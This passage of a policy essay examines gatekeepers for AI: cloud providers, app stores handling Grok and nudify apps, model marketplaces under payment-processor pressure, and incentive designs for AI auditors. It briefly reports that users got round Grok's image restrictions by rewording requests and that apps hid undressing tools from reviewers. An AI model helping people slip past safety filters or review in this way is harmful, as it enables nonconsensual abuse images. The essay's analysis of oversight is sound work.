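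Customers trust cloud providers with trade secrets, medical records and government files. If American providers began inspecting customers' work, some would move to foreign rivals or buy their own machines. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments. They propose relying on information that providers already collect for billing. This protects privacy reasonably well, but the provider learns little about whether a project is dangerous.

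Privacy already has limits, since some laws require providers to detect or report child sexual abuse material. Providers can look for this material by comparing files with known illegal images, but there is no comparable list of dangerous AI models that have yet to be trained.

*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a compromise, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This would help providers that want to act on their suspicions, but would not affect those that prefer not to look for misuse. A strict provider might also lose customers if they learned that its competitors reported less.

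A provider's power over its competitors is a more serious worry. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own models, so each could use safety as an excuse to slow down a rival. Parler sued Amazon, claiming that Amazon had cut it off partly to help Twitter, another Amazon customer. A judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, but the suspicion was predictable. Suspicion would be stronger if SpaceXAI cancelled Anthropic's contract on safety grounds and then used the freed machines to train Grok.

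Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have little effect on competition, because they would apply only to the largest providers and to customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That addresses the concern that small firms would struggle with the paperwork, but not the concern about rivals, who are among those providers and customers. If a provider could refuse customers only on published grounds, such as a missing licence, it would have less room for abuse but also less freedom to act on a danger the rules had not anticipated.

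### Whether few sellers make a strong gate

The best case for relying on cloud providers is that frontier developers have no good substitute for them. A developer that dislikes its auditors can publish its own test results instead, but training a frontier model takes more chips than most companies can supply. If the few companies with enough chips all refused to provide them, little of the work would move elsewhere, and the largest projects would have to stop or wait.

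A single provider has much less power, because developers spread their business. If Google withdrew, Anthropic would still have Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, but replacing the missing capacity would probably take a long time. Zinner reports that Anthropic has already ordered capacity using Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. One large provider could therefore delay a frontier developer considerably, even if it could not stop the developer entirely.

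Concentration helps only if the few sellers are willing to refuse service, and they have large contracts and ownership stakes to protect. Concentration may also be temporary. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. Google already trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so no outside cloud provider can refuse it service. Egan and Heim, and later Heim and colleagues, want the option of applying the same rules to companies that supply their own computing power.

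## Judging app stores and model marketplaces

Even a developer with its own data centres needs a way to reach customers. On phones, developers have mostly done this through Apple's App Store or Google's Play Store, which take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps. Few app makers can do without either, so both stores can refuse a client with little risk of losing it for good.

Model marketplaces have much less power than app stores. Hugging Face and Civitai host files that anyone can download and post on another site, so removing a model may only change where people find it.

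According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app, and developers who try to trick them lose their accounts. Some of the rules are vague. Apple bans content that is "just plain creepy", and explains where it draws the line by quoting a Supreme Court justice, "I'll know it when I see it". A store with few rivals has less need to please its clients than New York's emissions testers had, but vague rules still make it easier for the store not to act against an app that would be awkward to remove.

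### How Apple handled Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and sometimes of children. Many of the images appeared on Musk's social network, X. Three senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps, at least until Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). They said the images plainly broke both stores' rules, including Apple's bans on creepy and pornographic content. They asked for an answer by January 23 (PhoneArena, *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X*).

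Both apps stayed in both stores. But Apple had been pressuring xAI in private, as it told the senators in a January 30 letter that NBC News later obtained. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After the next round it was largely satisfied with X, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version of Grok.

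Over the same period xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. NBC News reported that users could still get round some of these limits by rewording their requests. By April the Grok app was refusing to undress women in uploaded photos on both iPhones and Android phones, according to tests in the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. (The Tech Transparency Project is an American non-profit that investigates technology companies.)

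Apple does not deserve all the credit, because regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were also investigating. Still, xAI had no other good way to put an app on most iPhones, so it was much more likely to fix Grok than to leave the App Store. In the refusal condition, s was low. It is less clear what Google asked of xAI, if anything.

Fixing Grok's own app did not fix every app that used the same model. The April testers also tried Uncensored AI, a small iPhone app that sent users' pictures to xAI. The app turned a photo of a clothed woman into a topless one. Its developer expressed surprise and tightened the settings, but kept using Grok. Apple reviews each app separately, even though many apps can use the same model.

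### Apps that undress people

Grok was the most famous example, but there were others. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (January 2026) counted "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos or put them in minimal clothing. It found 64 different apps, with 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's and 38 in both. AppMagic, an analytics firm, estimated that users had downloaded them 705 million times and spent $117 million. Google's rules specifically ban apps that claim to undress people.

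In April the Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results for seven search terms in Apple's and Google's app stores. About 40% of the apps it tested in each store could digitally undress women. In October it set up accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that the accounts had access to 135 nudify apps, with a combined 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

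The thirtyfold increase in nine months overstates the market's growth. The October searches included ordinary phrases such as "AI photo editor", which probably brought in popular apps that most people use for something else. AppMagic's figures also cover everything an app has ever sold, not just its undressing function. The counts are good evidence that the stores were failing to enforce their rules, but they don't measure how many abusive images people made.

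| 2026 | Who raised the problem | What they found | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | 55 apps at Google, 47 at Apple | Google removed 31 and Apple 28 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg | 20 apps at Google, 18 at Apple, from a few searches | Google removed 7 and Apple 15 |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 13 apps across the two stores | Apple removed several |
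| October | Tech Transparency Project | 135 apps within a 13-year-old's reach | Both removed some; Apple tightened its rules |
| November | Outside researchers | A network of over 400 apps and websites | Apple removed 19 apps |

The July removals followed cease-and-desist letters to both companies. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports the letters, and *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) describes Apple's response. The November figures come from *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) and *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026).

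All these removals came after outsiders complained, much like the cloud providers' refusals, though here too any quiet rejections would go uncounted.

Fear of losing clients does not explain the failures very well. Collart, one of the apps in the January report, had lifetime earnings of a little over $2 million across both stores. The maximum commission on that is about $600,000, a small sum for two of the richest companies in the world. The maximum commission on all 135 apps in the October report would be substantial, at about $1.2 billion, but many of those apps could probably have kept selling after dropping one function.

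It seems more likely that the stores lost little by not looking for nudify apps. Most victims never installed the app, so they cannot punish a store by taking their business elsewhere. The stores also sold ads for these apps. In April, three searches in Apple's store each returned an ad for a nudify app as the first result.

Apple and Google could have checked their stores with little effort. In October the investigators tried 14 search terms on each of four accounts and tested the first 15 apps from each search. The stores blocked some of the terms, which left fewer than 600 results, including repeats. Apple and Google could run the same searches every week.

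Reviewers might still miss apps that change after approval. An app's AI usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can show reviewers a harmless photo editor and switch on the undressing tool later. Gangwar reports that the network that was discovered in November hid its tools until after installation.

*Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reported that Apple changed its rules on October 16. The Tech Transparency Project had asked Apple for comment three days earlier. Apps that carry users' content must now prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Under another new rule, developers who disguise an app's purpose during review risk expulsion, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026). But the April version of Apple's guidelines already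 banned hidden features and allowed Apple to expel repeat offenders. The clearer wording may deter some developers, but reviewers still have to find the hidden tools.

Age limits have a similar weakness, because both stores base them on developers' own descriptions of their apps. In the April tests, 31 nudify apps were rated suitable for minors, so parental controls that rely on those ratings let them through. Removing an app did not always help either, since the apps kept working on the October test phones after the stores withdrew them.

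### Do large clients get more time?

The senators thought Apple and Google were too lenient with Musk. They contrasted the stores' treatment of X and Grok with their quick removal of apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement. AppleInsider noted that ICEBlock was one of these apps.

Grok got several chances in private, but so did some small apps. In January Apple removed 28 of the apps on the Tech Transparency Project's list and warned other developers to fix theirs. In April Google's store still carried two apps that their developers had changed after the January report, although both would still put a woman in a bikini.

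There is also a respectable reason to give X more time. Removing it would have punished the millions of people who use it for news and conversation, along with the people making the images. A store loses less of value when it removes an app whose main attraction is undressing people in images. The immigration apps don't settle the question, because the Department of Homeland Security had pressed for their removal, and political influence may have mattered more than a client's size.

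A large client may get more patience from the stores once it is caught, but a small one is less likely to be caught. Bodiva, an app that digitally undressed people at the tap of a button, had been available since February 2025 and had only about 10,000 downloads when the investigators found it almost a year later. Grok's failures were in the news within days. Grok is only one case, and a proper test for favouritism would compare apps that broke the same rule but earned the stores very different amounts.

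### Opening phones to rival stores

Competition authorities and courts have been trying to weaken Apple's and Google's control over phones, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers can offer iPhone apps through other stores in the European Union and Japan, and also from their own websites in the European Union. In June 2026 Apple changed its guidelines to refer more generally to "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026).

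Apple still checks these apps through notarisation, a review that applies only some of its rules. In the April 2026 guidelines, these rules covered physical harm, data security, hidden features and honest age ratings, but left out the bans on offensive and pornographic content and the duty to moderate what users post. An app that hid an undressing tool would therefore break the notarisation rules, while one that advertised the tool openly might not, although it could still break the law. Apple also reserves the right to block apps with hidden features from being installed through any store.

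In the United States, the pressure has fallen on Google, which lost an antitrust case brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. The two companies proposed a settlement but withdrew it in July 2026, which put a stricter 2024 court order back into force. Since July 22, Google has had to carry rival stores inside the American Play Store and give them access to its catalogue, except apps whose developers opt out (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*). In August, the judge gave Google a week to make those stores easier to find (Campbell, 2026, *Google must make it easier to install alternative app stores, judge orders*).

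Google can still set some conditions for rival stores, which must block malware, respect intellectual property and let users update and uninstall apps, according to an Ars Technica report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*. Those conditions are meant to protect phones and copyright, and would do little to stop an otherwise compliant app from producing deepfakes of people other than the user.

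Google has a voluntary programme outside the United States that makes it simpler to install a registered app store on newer Android phones. *Android opens enrollment for program that brings one-tap sideloading for app stores* (McNeal, 2026) reported that stores could enrol from late October 2026 and that the simpler installation was due to start on December 1.

All of this should raise displacement, but by how much depends on whether users follow the refused app. Suppose Google refuses an app that would have attracted a million users, and a rival store accepts it and brings in 50,000. Displacement is 100% by the earlier definition, because the only refused client was accepted elsewhere. But if harm is proportional to the number of users, the refusal has prevented 95% of it. If the 50,000 who follow are the most determined abusers and would have caused half the harm, the refusal has prevented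 only half. Easier installation lowers the share of harm prevented in both cases, because more users follow the app.

For now the rivals are small. Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, told the American court that the proposed settlement was unlikely to let them overcome Google's lead in users and apps "in a timely manner". But there has always been some displacement. Apple's guidelines direct dissatisfied developers to the open internet, and the network that researchers exposed in November included websites as well as apps.

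Competition between stores could also improve screening in some cases, because users choose the store. Parents might prefer a store that tests apps instead of trusting developers' age ratings, just as the best insurers paid S&P for a stricter rating. But someone who wants an app to make fake nude images of a classmate will prefer the laxer store, and the classmate has no say in which store they use.

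The senators pointed out that tolerating Grok would undermine Apple's and Google's claims, "in public and in court", that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Those safety claims have helped both companies defend their control over phones, which is worth far more to them than the commission on any app. The threat of losing that control may therefore make them stricter, but they will have one less reason to be strict once they have lost it.

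### What a model marketplace can check

Model marketplaces have never had that kind of control. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) is an early account of how these marketplaces deal with harmful uploads, based on incidents at Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub. It describes AI models as one of the hardest things any platform has had to govern, because a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool.

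A moderator can look at a photo and decide whether it breaks the rules, but a model is a file of numbers whose output depends on what the user asks for. The moderator can read the model's description, look at sample images or run the model, but someone else may later get quite different results.

Gorwa and Veale describe four useful but limited practices that marketplaces have developed. The first is licensing, in which the publisher forbids certain uses. This gives the publisher or the site grounds to act against someone who breaks the terms, but neither can normally see what people do with a file on their own computers.

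Sites can also restrict access. On Hugging Face, a publisher can "gate" a model, so people must share their contact details and accept conditions before they download it. Gating discourages casual misuse and leaves a record of who has the file, but it does not stop an approved user from posting a copy elsewhere.

Automated moderation can search for banned names, images or files, and works best on material the site has already identified. Some sites develop their rules in the open, which lets users object to a bad rule before it takes effect. If these measures fail, the site can take a model down, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

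### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai's history shows how a marketplace that is reluctant to refuse business can start doing so. The site specialises in image-generating models, and many of its users shared models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*, Civitai let users offer rewards for new models, including ones of particular people, in a virtual currency that they could buy with real money. At least one reward was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

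Payment companies had not objected at first. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe was processing payments for sites that produced nonconsensual sexual images, while refusing to serve lawful adult businesses.

In 2025 payment companies began to press Civitai over its content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai first banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from making money from models of real people, and made those models harder to find. Despite these changes, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai would lose card payments from May 23, so it could no longer sell its currency or new memberships by card.

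On May 22 Civitai announced it was removing all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai had already lost one processor, and the companies that might replace it wanted the ban too. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

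After Civitai removed the models, many of their creators moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, again because of payment companies, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported. On Hugging Face, users reposted more than 5,000 of the models that Civitai had banned, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

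Those 5,000 models are some of the best evidence of displacement for any AI gatekeeper, because someone traced specific refused items to a new host. To calculate a displacement rate, we would need to know how many models Civitai removed. If it removed 10,000, at least 50% moved to Hugging Face, and if it removed 50,000, at least 10% did. We would also need to know how many people used the copies, because Civitai offered a large audience and on-site image generation tools, and a model may have lost many of its casual users when it moved.

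Payment companies were more effective than any one marketplace because both Civitai and Tensor.Art needed them. They would have less influence over a site that earned nothing from deepfake models. Hugging Face hosts most files for free and makes its money largely from business customers, so a threat to stop card payments for these models might have little effect on it, and public embarrassment might have more.

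App stores and model marketplaces therefore fail in nearly opposite ways. Apple could remove a nudify app, lose almost nothing and keep the app off most iPhones, but it often did not look for such apps. After May 2025, Civitai refused a whole category of models, but people could still download thousands of them from another site. Weakening a dominant app store would likewise make it easier to get refused apps elsewhere, and would not necessarily make the store more willing to refuse them.

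For more dangerous models, a marketplace's refusal would prevent even less misuse. Most people who would misuse an image model are not very determined, so making it harder to find prevents some abuse. Someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably go to much more trouble, and would need only one surviving copy of a suitable model.

### Lawful speech and open research

Strong private gatekeepers can also block things that nobody should suppress. The immigration apps are the clearest example here. Officials wanted them removed and the stores complied, although the senators say the reporting was lawful. Because only two stores mattered, officials had to persuade only two companies.

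Payment companies have an even wider reach. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reported that Fansly, a site where many people sell lawful adult material, effectively banned content involving furries (human-like animal characters) and blamed its payment processors. Civitai banned any depiction of a real person, even images mild enough for children. The ban therefore covered not only abusive images but also political satire and portraits that the subject might have welcomed. A company that mainly wants to avoid trouble has little reason to exempt them.

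Researchers have a similar complaint about marketplaces. Gorwa and Veale note that sites such as Hugging Face make it easier for hundreds of thousands of users to work with AI. Some of those users need harmful models for research, for example to build tools that detect deepfakes. Gating access to these models suits such users better than removing the models, provided that someone reads their applications and does not favour large institutions.

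These are good reasons to object to vague rules and secret pressure. They are weaker against a narrow, published ban on nonconsensual sexual images of real people, since few people would defend such images as speech or research. Apple's October rule on intimate images is closer to such a ban than its rule against "creepy" content.

Rival stores offer some protection against bad refusals, because people can still get a lawful app elsewhere if Apple, or an official behind it, blocks it. Notarisation is a partial compromise, since Apple keeps its checks on security and physical harm but gives up much of its say over taste. But deepfakes don't damage the user's phone and seldom cause physical injury, so under this narrower review Apple has little more say over them than over other content it dislikes.

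## Choosing who selects, pays and checks the gatekeeper

App stores and model marketplaces mostly became stricter when outsiders put pressure on them. A law can apply steadier pressure by changing the terms of the refusal condition, q(D + V) > sF. Here q is the chance that harm is traced to the gatekeeper, D is the damages it would pay, V is the reputation it would lose, s is the chance that a refused client leaves, and F is that client's value. Some reforms improve one term while worsening another.

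### Assigning the gatekeeper

Assigning gatekeepers to clients reduces s to almost zero. The United States nearly did this for the ratings of structured securities such as CDOs.

In May 2010, the US Senate passed a plan to stop issuers from choosing the credit rating agency for a first rating. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reprints the plan in its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*. Issuers would have applied to a new board, on which investors would have held most of the seats. The board would have chosen an agency by a method such as a lottery or rotation, ignoring the issuer's preference, and given more work to agencies with better records. An agency could have declined an assignment, but the SEC would have published the agency's reasons.

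The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, required the SEC to study the plan and then adopt it, or a better alternative, if the SEC judged that necessary. The SEC reported in December 2012 and held a public roundtable in May 2013, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, but it did not write the rule.

The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) explains that the SEC's staff had found that issuers might keep shopping for ratings by hiring more agencies to provide supplementary ones. The Senate's plan allowed this but would have required issuers to say which rating the board had assigned. That label would not have helped if, for example, a bond index used the middle of three grades, because an assigned AA and two AAA ratings chosen by the issuer would still give the bond a grade of AAA.

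Manns argues in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* that a board would struggle to reward good rating agencies because their performance is hard to measure. The board would need a benchmark, and agencies may adjust their methods to suit it instead of judging risk better. They may also copy one another, since an agency that does what the others do never looks worse than they do. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, is more optimistic about measurement, because American agencies already have to publish statistics on how their ratings performed. There would be much less evidence on AI auditors, because catastrophes are too rare to show which auditors are accurate.

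Until 1984, South Korea's professional body for accountants assigned a financial auditor to every company. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) reports that people thought the audits were poor because auditors had no incentive to improve. Companies then chose their own auditors, and critics blamed poor audits on "unfettered competition among auditors". From 1991, the financial regulator assigned auditors only to certain companies, such as those with heavy debts or a record of breaking securities law.

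Bae and colleagues found no consistent improvement under the 1991 system. Assigned auditors worked fewer hours, and their clients' accounts showed more signs of manipulated earnings. An earlier study by Kim and Yi had found less manipulation, but that result changed when Bae and colleagues also compared each company's years with an assigned auditor to its years with an auditor it chose. A later version of the paper, by Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), found no improvement either.

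The Korean system was a weak form of assignment. Assignments usually lasted only a year or two, and 53% of companies then kept the assigned auditor, so auditors still had a reason to please their clients. However, the results were similar when assignments lasted more than three years. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest under a system that combined assignment with central payment and back-checks. The Korean evidence suggests that assignment alone may achieve little.

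### Making clients change auditors

Rotation lets the client choose its gatekeeper but limits how long it can keep the same one, which slowly reduces F. FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) reported that European Union rules require listed companies, banks and insurers to change auditors after ten years, or after 20 if they invite bids and 24 if they use joint auditors. An auditor earning $2 million a year from a client could lose $18 million in fees after the first year of a ten-year term, but only $2 million after the ninth.

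Rotation may do more by raising q, because the next auditor will look at the same client with no stake in defending earlier approvals. In 2019 Korea introduced a system in which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator then appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that the system was associated with better financial reporting. But Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that one measure of manipulated earnings had already fallen from 0.016 to zero in the year before the appointed auditors arrived. Companies argue that the prospect of a new auditor caused the improvement, not the regulator's choice of one. That is plausible, since the old auditors knew that another auditor would soon review the accounts.

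Korean companies also complained about the cost. Their average audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million a few years later, according to an industry survey in Asia Business Daily's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Some of the increase came from new rules on how many hours an audit should take.

*Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) found evidence in Europe that a new audit firm takes a fresh look at the most important parts of the accounts. A new partner from the same firm may have less influence. The *Study on the Audit Directive* found that the European reforms made auditors more independent but did not increase competition as intended. Clients often invited smaller firms to bid, but those firms were less likely to take part or win when the client was complex. Frontier AI developers are very complex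 clients, so rotation among AI auditors might also favour a few large firms.

### Changing who pays

S&P's grades rose after it began charging issuers in 1974. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the rise saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in interest, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. But *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* reports that issuer-paid ratings also became better at predicting default, so changing who pays can affect accuracy as well as leniency.

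A gatekeeper paid by users would worry about losing those users as customers, rather than the companies it checks. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to a company's credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began rating the same company. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that managers disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company.

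But investor-paid ratings are not necessarily better. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. The improvement Xia found may have come from adding a second rating agency with different customers, which could help even if the second agency is less accurate than the first.

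Users can have conflicts of interest too. An investor who already owns a bond may not want its rating to fall. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), clients' investment positions biased participants' ratings, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Similarly, a business that has built its products on an AI model would rather not pay for a report that makes the model unusable.

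A levy could fund a common pool that pays auditors, so that neither developers nor their customers could withhold the fee after an unwelcome verdict. But if developers still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would attract more of them and earn more from the pool. New York's emissions testers, for example, had a reason to please drivers even though they charged fixed fees. Pooling therefore reduces F only if someone other than the developers assigns the work.

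### Liability for a negligent approval

Liability raises D, but gatekeepers may refuse to work if their liability is too high. American law makes accountants and other experts liable for certain false statements in the documents for a public offering. An SEC rule exempted the recognised rating agencies from this liability until the Dodd-Frank Act repealed the rule in July 2010.

*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) reports that the agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings in offering documents, and that some companies said they could not sell bonds without them. On July 22, the day after President Obama signed the Act, the SEC told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out. The exception was due to expire in January 2011, but the SEC extended it indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service reported that it was still in effect in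 2024.

The three largest agencies issued about 94% of outstanding structured-finance ratings at the time, so the SEC could not easily test whether they meant their threat. It feared that parts of the bond market would stop working. Partnoy thinks that another agency might have accepted the liability, or that the market might have adapted, but the SEC gave way too quickly for anyone to find out. If Illinois made its few AI auditors fully liable for a catastrophe, they could likewise force the state to choose between dropping the liability and leaving developers without an audit.

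Accountants accept liability for their work on offering documents, so the threat of damages does not always drive gatekeepers away. Manns proposes letting issuers sue agencies for gross negligence, with a cap on damages. An AI auditor might tolerate a $50 million cap, but a 2% chance of paying that amount would add only $1 million to the expected cost of approving an unsafe system.

More liability could also make gatekeepers defensive. Partnoy cites research that found credit ratings became less informative after the Dodd-Frank Act. Some commentators blame greater regulatory scrutiny, though he doubts this was the cause. An AI auditor afraid of being sued might fill its report with warnings that no customer could use.

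### Inspecting the gatekeeper

Inspection raises q, but only if a bad finding has consequences. The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings examines every recognised rating agency each year, yet usually does not name the agencies it criticises. Partnoy describes a 2015 report in which the office found that one of the larger agencies had used incorrect methods on "numerous occasions". The office recommended improvements but punished nobody. The SEC refused Partnoy's request for the names, so investors could not tell which agency to stop trusting.

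The US accounting oversight board, which Congress created in 2002, publishes reports on the audit firms it inspects and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. It must inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years.

Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out for years, which let researchers compare auditors that faced inspection with those that did not. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) made this comparison for foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in internal controls and allowed less manipulation of earnings. The two groups had not differed before inspectors had access. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox,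 2017) reported that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls after inspectors found more faults in their work. This evidence is encouraging for Illinois's AI audits, which will also cover internal controls.

Neither study randomly assigned inspections, so other reforms may explain some of the difference. Inspection can also fail if auditors know in advance which audits will be inspected. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees the firm had hired, and revised some of the records for those audits. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI audit inspector would have to stop its staff from leaking inspection plans to win jobs at the firms they inspect.

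### Limiting the number of gatekeepers

Limiting entry should raise V, because each gatekeeper would have more future profit to lose, and lower s, because clients would have fewer alternatives. But the extra profit gives a gatekeeper a reason to be careful only if it could lose that profit by being careless.

Moody's is a warning that a gatekeeper can prosper after failing. Its ratings failed spectacularly in the financial crisis, yet its share price rose about 355% between July 2010 and January 2017, compared with 112% for the S&P 500, and its operating profit was 42% of revenue in 2015. Partnoy attributes this success to rules and investment policies that still required ratings.

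Registration can keep rivals out even if the law does not limit their number. Ten credit rating agencies were registered in March 2024, but three earned 91% of the revenue. *Unfinished Business*, published by the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that the Dodd-Frank Act's registration and reporting rules made entry more expensive. It would prefer to abolish the registration system, whereas Manns would use regulatory incentives to break up the largest agencies.

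For AI auditors, a test of competence seems safer than a fixed number of licences. It would keep out incompetent firms, however low their prices, but still let capable newcomers in. If licences expired regularly, incumbents would also have to show that they could still do the work.

### A common rule or a state evaluator

A common minimum standard lowers s because a client cannot avoid it by changing gatekeepers. For example, if every auditor had to reject developers that had not tested their models' ability to help with biological weapons, a developer that skipped the tests would gain nothing by looking for a more lenient auditor.

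The rule must be specific enough to enforce. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audits in fields such as finance, transport and health care, and found that nearly all had specific standards. They contrast these with audits of companies' social and environmental conduct, where vague standards can lead auditors to approve existing practices without improving them. But a specific AI test can become outdated within months, and developers can prepare for it without making their systems safer. Auditors would therefore need discretion to look for other problems, which would give them some room to be lenient.

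A state evaluator would not lose income by refusing a client, so F would be close to zero, but it could still miss important risks. Raji and colleagues describe how NIST, the US standards agency, tested commercial face-recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, though it had no obvious commercial reason to overlook them. After outside researchers drew attention to the problem, NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Governments that test AI themselves should therefore let outsiders test it too.

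### Five developers and four auditors

Suppose five frontier developers each need an annual audit and only four firms are qualified to do it. A public body charges the developers a levy, assigns auditors by lottery and sends a separate team to repeat a fifth of the tests in each audit. The team works for a government laboratory or a university and does no audits of its own, because the four auditors might go easy on each other if they checked each other's work.

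As an invented example, suppose five audits cost $10 million each, including $2 million of profit for the auditor. Back-checks cost another $10 million and administration $3 million, bringing the total to $63 million. If the developers had combined revenue of $126 billion, a levy of 0.05% would cover the total. A company at Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million would pay $250,000, far less than the price of its own audit.

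Each auditor does an average of 1.25 audits a year and earns $2.5 million a year from them. At a 5% discount rate, its place in the scheme (V) is worth $50 million. A bad approval has a 2% chance of leading to harm traced to the auditor, which would then lose its place and pay damages capped at $50 million. At that cap, the expected cost of approving an unsafe system is $2 million. A back-check has a 20% chance of repeating the test the system should have failed. If the public body expels an auditor it catches, the expected cost rises by $10 million.

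Suppose developers choose their auditors instead. If losing a developer would cost an auditor $8 million, and half of refused developers leave, each refusal costs the auditor $4 million on average.

So far we have assumed that the auditor already knows the system is unsafe, but it also needs a reason to find out. Suppose careful testing would cost the auditor an extra $2.5 million and have a one in four chance of finding a problem serious enough to justify refusal. The auditor gains financially from careful testing only if the testing saves it more than $2.5 million on average.

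| Arrangement | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of refusing | Average saving from careful testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no back-check | $2m | $4m | $0 | Approves even a system it knows is unsafe |
| Assigned, no back-check | $2m | $0 | $0.5m | Would refuse, but does not test carefully |
| Developer chooses, back-check | $12m | $4m | $2m | Would refuse, but does not test carefully |
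| Assigned, back-check | $12m | $0 | $3m | Tests carefully and refuses |

In this example, either reform alone makes the auditor willing to refuse, but careful testing is worthwhile only with both. This may be one reason assigning auditors did not clearly improve Korean audits.

The result also depends on a credible threat of expulsion. If the body only suspended a careless auditor for a year, the auditor would lose $2.5 million instead of $50 million, and careful testing would save it only about $0.6 million on average. The body might well hesitate to expel an auditor, because the remaining three would have to do all five audits.

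With eight qualified auditors, expelling one would be easier, but each would have only half as much future profit to lose. Careful testing would then save an auditor $1.6 million, again too little to make it worthwhile. Repeating slightly more than a third of the tests would restore the incentive, at an extra cost of about $7 million a year. More back-checks could therefore make up for auditors having less to lose in a more competitive market, if there were enough people to do them.

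To discourage needless refusals, the checkers should repeat some failed tests as well as passed ones, and the body should penalise unfounded failures.

### What could go wrong

The shortage of experts would be the hardest problem. The scheme needs four audit firms and a separate team of checkers, but the field has only a few hundred specialists. Conflicts of interest would reduce the choice further. If each auditor had commercial ties to two of the five developers, a developer would have 2.4 eligible auditors on average. The lottery might then have to draw from just two firms, or include one with a conflict.

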